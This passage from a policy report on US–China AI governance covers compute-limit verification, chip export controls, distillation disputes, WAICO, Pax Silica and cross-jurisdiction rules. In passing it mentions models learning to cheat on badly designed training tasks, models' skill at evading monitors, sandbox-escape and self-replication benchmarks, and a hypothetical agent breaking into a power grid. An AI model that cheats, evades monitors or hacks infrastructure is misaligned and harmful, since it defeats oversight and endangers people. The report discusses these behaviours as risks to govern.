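**Devices on the chip or the network.** A chip could, in principle, keep a tamper-proof record of its work, or block model training that lacks permission. In a simpler scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is occupied, which protects company secrets.

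Inspectors could also monitor traffic on the cables between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, while a chatbot can answer many users on separate small groups of chips. The traffic is therefore a clue to whether the chips are being used for a large training run, though an owner who wanted to cheat would try to disguise it.

Most of the verification technology is still being researched. Bucknall and colleagues say that the development of secure hardware checks is at an early stage, and that the devices would have to withstand physical tampering by their owners. Scher and colleagues add that an owner might not install the software update that turns the check on. They would therefore start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, and move to hardware checks once those work.

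**Power and satellite data.** Big data centres are hard to hide because they need power lines and cooling equipment, and they give off heat that satellites can see. Belfield estimates that the largest training run feasible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Governments already have the satellites and don't need permission to use them.

But this method misses small sites. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them, with their servers and cooling, need perhaps 1.5 megawatts, which is what a factory might use. As the next calculation shows, 1,000 chips are enough to break the draft treaty's limit in about a month.

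Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could protect and reward those who report a secret project. Interviews and whistleblowing may be the best way to catch violations that leave no physical trace, such as banned research into better algorithms. They would work less well where people could be imprisoned for espionage after talking to a foreign inspector, and China's counter-espionage law is broad enough to make people fear this. American staff also sign confidentiality agreements, and the United States prosecutes people who pass trade secrets to foreign governments. A treaty would need to explicitly exempt these interviews and reports from such restrictions in both countries.

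Placing outside evaluators inside the company is a stronger form of the same idea. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give such evaluators about the same access as its own risk teams. They would check how much AI research AI is doing, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

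The first results show that outside checks are possible but limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) published the evaluator's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it could help competing developers. METR is a friendly American non-profit that Anthropic had let in. A Chinese government inspector would probably see much less, as would an American one at DeepSeek.

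| Method | Ready to use? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of new chips | Yes, once there is a law | Older, smuggled and undeclared chips |
| Inspections of known sites | Yes, with the owner's consent | Secrets inspectors might see; unknown sites |
| Satellites and power records | Yes, for very large sites | Small sites; what the chips are doing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Partly | Fear of prosecution |
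| Evaluators inside companies | Just starting, at home | No precedent with a rival country |
| Checks built into chips or networks | No, mostly research | Tampering |
| Mathematical proof of how someone trained a model | No, research only | Far from practical for large models |

The verification methods that are ready to use could probably detect a huge secret data centre, but would have difficulty detecting a mid-sized one. They also can't yet prove that a declared data centre is being used only for what its owner says.

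### Why a fixed limit loses its hold

The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by how many the chips can do each second. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, but in real training perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ of those are useful. With 1,000 chips, the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations takes

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

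A violation using 16 chips, the largest group that the treaty would leave unmonitored, would take about five years. The treaty's limits are meant to make cheating at that scale too slow to be worth much trouble.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that this efficiency triples each year. If it grew sixfold instead, the 29 days would shrink to about five after one year.

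| Time to reach the ability that 10²⁴ operations buy today | 1,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 29 days | 5 years |
| After one year, at threefold a year | 10 days | 20 months |
| After one year, at sixfold a year | 5 days | 10 months |
| After two years, at threefold a year | 3 days | 7 months |
| After two years, at sixfold a year | 19 hours | 50 days |

After two years at the sixfold rate, a group of chips too small to attract an inspector's attention could take seven weeks to train a model that the treaty was written to prevent. The run would use about 2.8 × 10²² operations, far below the level the treaty bans, though it would still require approval and monitoring. After about two years and seven months, the run would need fewer than 10²² operations, and the treaty would require neither. At the threefold rate, reaching that point would take just over four years.

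The council could keep lowering the limit, but to keep pace with sixfold yearly progress, it would have to go from 16 chips to fewer than three after one year and less than half a chip after two. At that point it would be regulating home computers. This is Scher and colleagues' main reason for restricting research. A halt would probably slow the improvements somewhat even without a research ban, because researchers test new algorithms on large numbers of chips. But a single invention can also bring a large jump. By one estimate they cite, the transformer design behind today's chatbots cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

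Biden's executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In 2024 Belfield called this an emerging standard for extra scrutiny and expected governments to raise it over time. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that on 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶, and many of them much less. Claude models are among the strongest in the world, so a rule meant to cover the most powerful AI would have left out most of them.

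Computing power still matters. ChinaTalk notes that each further step in ability takes several times as much of it, so the chip shortage holds Chinese companies back. A company with ten times the chips will usually build the better model. But the number of operations that indicates a dangerous model one year may indicate an ordinary one the next.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing a limit on pretraining loss instead, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would stop at an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go on. A better algorithm wouldn't get around this limit in the same way, because the limit applies to the model's performance rather than the effort spent training it.

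Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but sees serious drawbacks. The measure leaves out the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. IT之家 gives figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on an index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
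|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss but very different abilities. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Such a limit might also push companies to rely more on the second stage of training, where badly designed practice tasks can teach a model to cheat.

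Kaplan would instead combine several measures. Developers would test finished models for general ability and for skill at evading monitors, and would track how much AI is speeding up their own research. Outside auditors would work inside the company. The company would wait for a period before using a new model to help build its successor.

This package is a better basis for a deal between Washington and Beijing because it measures what people fear and remains effective as algorithms become more efficient. It is also harder to verify, because satellites and chip registers can't provide any of the evidence it requires. An inspector would have to test models before their release and see how the company uses them, which takes continuing access that Chinese rules don't give even to Chinese outside evaluators.

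## How far have chips, models and capital already been separated?

Chips are the most separated of the three, yet in 2026 Chinese companies still got nearly half their AI computing power from chips rented abroad or smuggled in. Leading American companies shut Chinese users out of their models, but anyone in the United States can download many of the best Chinese models. The American and Chinese governments both restrict investment. China has also drafted export controls on AI, but by early December only a registration requirement was in force.

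### Four years of chip controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make the ones critical for military advantage.

| Date | American step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
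| October 2023 | Wider limits, which also caught slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and on more chipmaking equipment |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce President Biden's worldwide licensing plan, the AI Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | President Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers |
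| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies in other countries |

The December 2024 rule extended US export control jurisdiction to more foreign-made products, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

The H200 decision loosened the controls, but few Chinese orders followed because Beijing itself slowed the purchases. Shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, have since stopped, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026). Chinese companies that had planned to run their models on the H200 must now find an alternative.

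### Renting chips abroad

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access supplies 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22%, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Mint.

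The rule BIS released on 16 November targets the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Anyone supplying such chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs an American licence if they know the data centre gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed if the data centre later starts renting them to Chinese companies above that limit. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February, to get a licence or drop those customers.

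The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much arithmetic chips can do. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives 750 H100s or H200s. The figures are compatible because newer chips do more arithmetic, so fewer of them are needed to reach the limit.

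If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, 750 of them would take about five months to repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 and just over two years to train a model as large as China's biggest today. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for research without a licence, but not enough to compete at the frontier. It can't easily combine small rentals to get more, because data centres that share work count as one.

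Companies do not need a licence for the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, though some American companies are exempt.

BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so the department that leads the AI talks with China also led this restriction. The timing may have had little to do with AI safety. Days earlier Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting chips to China. He returned within 11 days. Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's White House, said the controversy was behind the rule.

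How much the rule achieves will depend on enforcement. Mint reports that only eight American export control officers worked abroad in 2025, with 20 due by the end of 2026. One of them visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check a company's Nvidia servers and saw dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones. Prosecutors say the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China.

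### Where Chinese chips stand

Chinese chips are more useful for running models than for training the largest ones. Chen Jing, an analyst quoted by Global Times, says processors from Huawei and Cambricon can already handle many of the tasks involved in running a model. The free software vLLM Ascend lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Huawei's chips, so the model no longer needs Nvidia's chips to run.

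Manufacturing is the harder problem. Another analyst, Xiang Ligang, names the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as a remaining bottleneck. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, increased its monthly capacity by about a tenth in a year, but that figure covers all its chips and is weak evidence of how many good AI processors it can make. Global Times is a state newspaper and has an incentive to praise domestic chips, so its admission about lithography is more convincing than its list of successes.

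### American models in China, Chinese models in America

Anthropic doesn't allow access from China, and OpenAI has blocked mainland developers from its services since 2024. China's registration rules for public-facing models would be an obstacle for both companies anyway.

The US government's June order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went much further. The Commerce Department cited national security, according to the Vietnamese report *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo* from Báo Quảng Ninh. A trade bulletin from Shenzhen's city government listed the ban on 22 June and its withdrawal in the 6 July issue.

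The order applied to all foreigners, so for a couple of weeks it separated the United States from every other country, including its allies. A British hospital using Fable would have been treated the same as a Chinese one.

The United States has since dropped its standing rule on exporting model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November chip rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, which had included a control on advanced weights. The June order suggests that the Commerce Department can still act quickly against a particular model without such a rule.

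In the other direction, Chinese models circulate fairly freely. Zhipu sells its models through Amazon's cloud service in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

A ban on Chinese users doesn't stop a Chinese company from distilling an American model if it can get access under false names. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often do this with their own models, but American companies' terms generally forbid competitors from doing it with theirs.

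On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy chief, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such systems in Thailand. Bessent then threatened sanctions and blacklisting. Moonshot denied the distillation and credited K3's gains to architectural changes. China's Commerce Ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, and promised to respond to any measures that seriously harmed Chinese interests, according to The Insider, a Russian news site citing Reuters.

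Outside researchers were sceptical too. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that they cited a lack of evidence and that some pointed to real technical innovations in K3.

The dates also count against the strongest version of the claim. Anthropic withdrew Fable after the June order, which came only three days after the model's public release. Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July, so even if it had secret access to Fable throughout, it had only about a month to use it. That might be enough time to refine a nearly finished model, but not to build one.

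Anthropic has published more specific evidence about its other models. In February it linked Moonshot to more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, made through hundreds of fake accounts. In September it raised the number of fake accounts to 5,380, most of them tied to Singapore and Japan, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. Anthropic said that Moonshot had forwarded users' questions to Claude, passed off the answers as Kimi's and later trained on them. In one case it counted nearly 300,000 such questions, most of them sent to its Opus model. It also accused DeepSeek and Xiaomi of distillation.

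Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed its count. But the detail Anthropic gives makes it likely that Moonshot used Claude on a large scale. The number of accounts doesn't show how much Claude's answers improved Kimi. Moonshot could settle part of the dispute by letting an outside auditor examine K3's training data, though it would have to reveal some of its most valuable secrets.

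### What China has adopted, and what it has only proposed

On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry and science ministry published Announcement 48, which would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 23 of the 40 concern AI, of which six would be banned from export and 17 would require a licence. The Commerce Ministry says it consulted research institutes, industry groups and major companies beforehand.

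These controls are not in force. Public comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal on 3 December.

One part did take effect at once and requires a company to register with the Commerce Ministry before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and suggests Beijing is gathering data before it decides what to license. Registration hasn't stopped open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered, then published models and licensed them abroad within a week of the announcement, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, which cites a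 state broadcaster's account.

The table summarises the draft, mostly from Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Treatment under the draft | AI technology or activity |
|---|---|
| Banned | Tools that write and disguise malicious code; agents for defence and other highly sensitive systems; models trained on "core" national data |
| Licence needed | Core technology of the most advanced models; tools that find software flaws; advanced agents; AI chip and memory design; software for very large chip clusters |
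| Automatic licence possible | Open-source release of restricted technology; use in a Chinese company's own data centres abroad; joint research |
| Free | Technology that is already public; use through an app, a website or a developer connection (API) |

A model counts as "most advanced" if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten. No Chinese model meets the first test yet. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Only four Chinese models met the second test in October, including Kimi K3. The third test is very broad because the ranking could be based on performance, number of users or safety score, so a company might need an export licence because its model is among the world's ten safest.

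The most interesting entry for safety is the ban on hacking technology. Colville says its benchmarks include generating malicious code, escaping sandboxes and self-replication. This would be the closest thing China has to a binding rule on dangerous capabilities, but it would apply only when the technology leaves the country. A company could still build such a model and use it in China.

The draft offers automatic licences only for restricted technology, so on a plain reading a company couldn't use one to publish the weights of a model that meets the ban's benchmarks. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rule is final.

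Some Chinese AI companies have become more careful. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, as Moonshot had done with K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The draft export rule may not have caused all of this, since Alibaba had kept a large model closed before and may want paying customers. Still, the draft appears to have done more than the companies' safety pledges to reduce the hacking abilities of open Chinese models.

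The Commerce Ministry's stated aim is to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but it also has commercial and strategic reasons. The Straits Times reports that Beijing added algorithms to the same catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. In published answers to reporters, the ministry also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in Shanghai in July. There would be no reason to favour those members if the rule were meant only to keep dangerous technology from spreading.

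### Investment

Limits on capital are the least visible part of the split. A US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bars Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or some kinds of military and surveillance AI. Epoch AI estimates that China's largest models were trained with about twice that much computation. The rule doesn't bind European or Gulf investors who act without American partners.

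China's best-known intervention involved Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. Under Announcement 48, a similar takeover must now be registered if it involves a listed technology, and would later need an export licence. ChinaTalk interprets this to mean that such a company could no longer escape Beijing's control by moving its headquarters abroad.

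A Chinese founder who wants American money therefore needs to satisfy both governments. Washington fears that American investors will strengthen Chinese AI, while Beijing fears that they will take it out of China.

### Do chip controls buy time?

Supporters say the controls delay dangerous Chinese models and give Washington something to bargain with. The claim about delay is fairly well supported. Chinese companies are short of chips, and Mint reports that the American lead of roughly six months is likely to widen. Xiang, the Chinese analyst, also expects the gap to last quite some time.

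The length of the delay depends on how fast developers learn to do more with fewer chips. If a company keeps a share *s* of its computing power, and efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, the company needs ln(1/*s*) ÷ ln(*g*) years to make up the loss.

| What China loses | Delay if efficiency triples each year | Delay if it grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips (24%) | 3 months | 2 months |
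| Rented and smuggled chips (46%) | 7 months | 4 months |

These are rough figures for a single cut in supply. The delay would be longer if Chinese companies also added new chips more slowly each year afterwards, or if the shortage slowed their research into better algorithms. It would be shorter if Washington granted many licences or if smuggling increased. A delay of a few months would still matter, since UK AISI estimated in July that the lag in hacking skill was only four to seven months. But the controls had been in place for almost four years by then, and the lag had been shrinking.

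The evidence that export controls give Washington leverage is weaker. American negotiators have kept export controls off the AI agenda, so they can't trade the existing controls for a concession on AI. They could bargain with the threat of new controls, but Washington imposed the November rule three days before Trump met Xi, and neither government has announced any concession on AI safety in return. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

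Some of the leverage may have worked against the United States. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

### Do they make Chinese AI harder to inspect?

Critics argue that the controls remove a reason for Beijing to cooperate and push Chinese companies towards hardware that outsiders can't examine. The evidence on cooperation is mixed, and nobody has shown that the chip rule caused the apparent delay to November's working-level talks.

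The worry about inspection is better founded. An American officer can ask to see a data centre in Malaysia, and its owner has good reason to agree because refusing could get the company blacklisted. The officer is far less likely to get into one in China. According to Mint, some people in the industry expect smaller operators with only Chinese customers to disappear from view and smuggle their chips into China. American officials would then be unable to inspect chips they could otherwise have counted.

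A move to Huawei's chips would make this worse. Devices that check how chips are used would be much easier to introduce on Nvidia's products, which are subject to American law, than on Huawei's. American rules also discourage outsiders from learning how Huawei's chips work. In May 2025 BIS warned that using them "risks violating" its regulations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). China's draft would also restrict exports of AI chip designs and cluster software.

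The controls aren't the only cause, though. Beijing's reluctance over the H200 suggests that it would have built up its own chip industry anyway. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom analyst, expects a long halt in Nvidia shipments to speed up a shift that is already happening. Outsiders can still test an open-weight model whatever chips its developer used. But they can't see how it was trained, or examine a model that a company keeps to itself, as Alibaba has done with its newest flagship.

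Washington could regain some of that visibility through the licences. It plans to decide applications under the November rule case by case, so it could let a Chinese company keep renting chips in Malaysia on condition that outside testers examine any model it trains on them before release. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January.

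## What rules and institutions is each side building?

China has founded an AI organisation with a treaty, a headquarters in Shanghai and 38 signatories. The United States has formed a coalition on chips, minerals and data centres. Some countries work with both groups. Neither group tests models or warns its members of accidents. The binding rules on dangerous AI abilities come mostly from the European Union and a few American states.

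### The Action Plan and WAICO

China presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Several of its 13 proposals deal with safety, and Concordia AI found them detailed. Countries would build shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests, exchange information about threats, and prepare for emergencies. Most Western testing institutes would probably agree with nearly all of this. But China issued the plan in the conference's name rather than the central government's, and had not publicly assigned any agency to carry it out.

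Premier Li Qiang also proposed an international AI organisation at that conference. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members as of August, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. Vietnam, Iran and Georgia were among those that joined after the ceremony. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's land and population, though a large share of that population is in China. No G7 or EU country signed in July, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

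The treaty needs only three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily, and Russia's government accepted it later that month. It is unclear whether a third country has followed.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the treaty article by article. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its tasks include coordinating its members' rules and technical standards, helping them build AI skills, and matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it. A Council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members must be present for such a vote. With 38 members, that means at least 26 present and, if all 26 vote, 18 in favour.

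China therefore has no veto under WAICO's voting rule. Its influence will come from hosting the organisation and supplying much of the technology. Companies may also give WAICO money if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort the organisation's purposes, so a Chinese AI company could help fund a body that coordinates standards in the countries where the company sells its products.

One of WAICO's four stated purposes is to address AI risks together, but there is little sign yet that it does so in practice. SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO's work: training and skills, matching supply with demand, and supporting the United Nations. None of them covers testing models or reporting incidents. The Council can create working groups at any time, so it could take up the Action Plan's proposal for sharing information about threats, which would be a good early sign that WAICO is about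 more than trade.

Poorer countries get more tangible benefits. China has promised 5,000 training places for developing countries, which it plans to offer through centres linked to groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, according to Chatham House. If all the places were split evenly among WAICO members, each country would get about 130. That would be a useful start for a small ministry but very little for a country as large as Indonesia. The bigger attraction is probably Chinese open-weight models, which a government can run on its own computers without anyone's permission.

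SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capacity and asks whether they will adopt Chinese standards by default. This could happen without coercion, because a country that trains its engineers on Chinese models and buys Chinese test software will find it easiest to copy Chinese rules too. UN Secretary-General António Guterres sounded less worried in public. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*.

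### The American coalition

On 23 July 2025, three days before the Shanghai conference opened, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting American AI. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data storage, models and applications, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. The aim is for other countries to build on American technology before they build on China's. The packages must include protection against hackers, but the order doesn't require anyone to test the models for dangerous abilities.

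Pax Silica, launched that December, deals with the supply chains behind such packages. It is based on three documents, each signed by a different set of countries.

| Document | Signers | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Secure supply of minerals, chips and energy |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 | Growth-friendly regulation, joint exports, more data centres |
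| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure; five planned working groups |

The counts for the first two come from ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The first is a declaration of intent and does not appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, takes part but has not signed the declaration.

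Signers of the June statement favour growth over strict AI regulation, according to the summary in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Business Standard's *India, 34 others sign statement on AI opportunity at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, told the summit that the future of AI "will not be determined by who regulates first".

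The November declaration is closer to a security pact. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the full text, in which the ten signers promise to guard technology against theft and "hostile actors", and ports, networks and power supplies against disruption. One of the planned working groups would cover "SI security and resilience". It could eventually discuss runaway agents, but the declaration is mostly about protecting AI from enemies and has very little on the harm AI could do to people. The vocabulary was also a compromise, with a footnote explaining that for some participants "super intelligence" means "artificial intelligence".

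One offshoot of Pax Silica could matter for AI safety. The Emirati company G42 has proposed a system that would continuously show where American chips are and who is using them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. The system is meant to reassure Washington that the chips haven't gone to China, but anyone checking compliance with a future limit on AI training would need much the same information. A system already working in Abu Dhabi would also be easier to propose to Beijing than one that hadn't been built.

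Safety testing happens in a separate network of government institutes, which the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The other first members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Members have run joint tests of models and compared methods. The network later dropped "safety" from its name, as the American institute had done. China isn't a member, so its institutes learn about this work mainly from what the members publish.

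### Washington against the states

The American side has no common set of AI rules to offer its partners. The federal government doesn't require companies to register or test powerful models, or to report accidents. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

US states have continued to regulate AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits of the biggest developers from 2028. American diplomats can therefore argue against strict AI rules abroad while the largest American AI companies, most of them based in California, follow such rules at home.

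### One agent in four places

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $1 billion releases an AI agent in China, California, New York and the EU in February 2027. The agent uses a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The table lists the company's main duties.

| | China | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | Registration before public release | Regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Registration as a large developer | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold |
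| Test | Set tests in 31 risk categories, mainly content | Whatever its own safety framework promises | Whatever its own safety framework promises | Evaluation for severe risks, including simulated attacks |
| Publish | Labels on AI-generated content | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | Safety framework | Summary of training data; labels on AI-generated content |
| Report an accident | Serious network incidents, usually within 4 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
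| Maximum penalty | Suspension; up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest network-security cases | $1 million per violation | $1 million, more for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Most of these duties overlap. California, New York and the EU all expect a written account of how a company finds and limits severe risks, and one document could be the basis for all three. The deadlines differ but don't conflict, because a company that meets the shortest one has time to meet the others.

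A company that learns its AI agent has broken into a power company and cut off the supply would face different reporting deadlines in different jurisdictions. If the incident falls under the Chinese rules, the company must tell the regulator there within four hours. The EU's code of practice allows two days, and New York allows three. California allows 15 days, or one day if the blackout puts lives in imminent danger. Nothing requires the Chinese regulator to share its report with the other three authorities, or requires them to share theirs with China.

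The EU can impose much larger fines than California. For a company with $1 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum of 3% is $30 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum rises to $1.5 billion and California's stays the same, so a large company has a stronger financial reason to comply with the EU's rules.

A few duties do conflict, nearly all of them because Chinese secrecy rules restrict disclosures that foreign authorities demand. Chinese regulations from 2021 forbid giving details of an unpublished software flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If the agent got in through such a flaw, a full report to EU authorities could break Chinese law. China's Data Security Law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without approval, which could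 stop a willing Chinese developer from opening its records to European inspectors.

Political content is a different problem because the company would have to release two versions of the agent. No European law forbids the company from answering questions about Tiananmen Square, but in China it must not answer them freely. A test of one version wouldn't fully apply to the other.

The size of the training run also determines which laws apply. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", while the California and New York laws start at 10²⁶. China's largest models, at about 2 × 10²⁵, therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models but outside both American laws, even when people in those states use them. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the company's 2026 Claude models were also below 10²⁶.

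### Bodies that cross the line

The United Nations has the widest membership and the least power over AI. In August 2025, its General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Magliveras points out that neither can produce binding rules and that nobody is discussing a UN treaty on AI. He thinks this makes WAICO more important, because it could draft rules and bring them into the UN's discussions. Washington and Beijing disagree about the UN's role, but both governments can use the panel and the Dialogue as a source of shared facts, provided American officials read the panel's work.

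The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, has fewer signatories and more practical content. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The main novelty is that American companies joined a safety arrangement without their government.

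Britain's Manchester Compact is still only a proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which gives the Compact a chance that the Paris Call didn't have but also lets either country weaken it. Human oversight is easy to agree on because Trump and Xi already say they want it, so a promise to disclose incidents would be a better test of the Compact.

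Both projects would depend on national reporting systems, because governments may not receive warnings to pass on unless companies have to report them. Most countries lack such systems. The World Internet Conference's November report found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

The EU isn't really on either side. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Less than six weeks later, it gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, including American ones. European officials evidently want American chips but don't want to adopt American views on regulation.

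### How other countries choose

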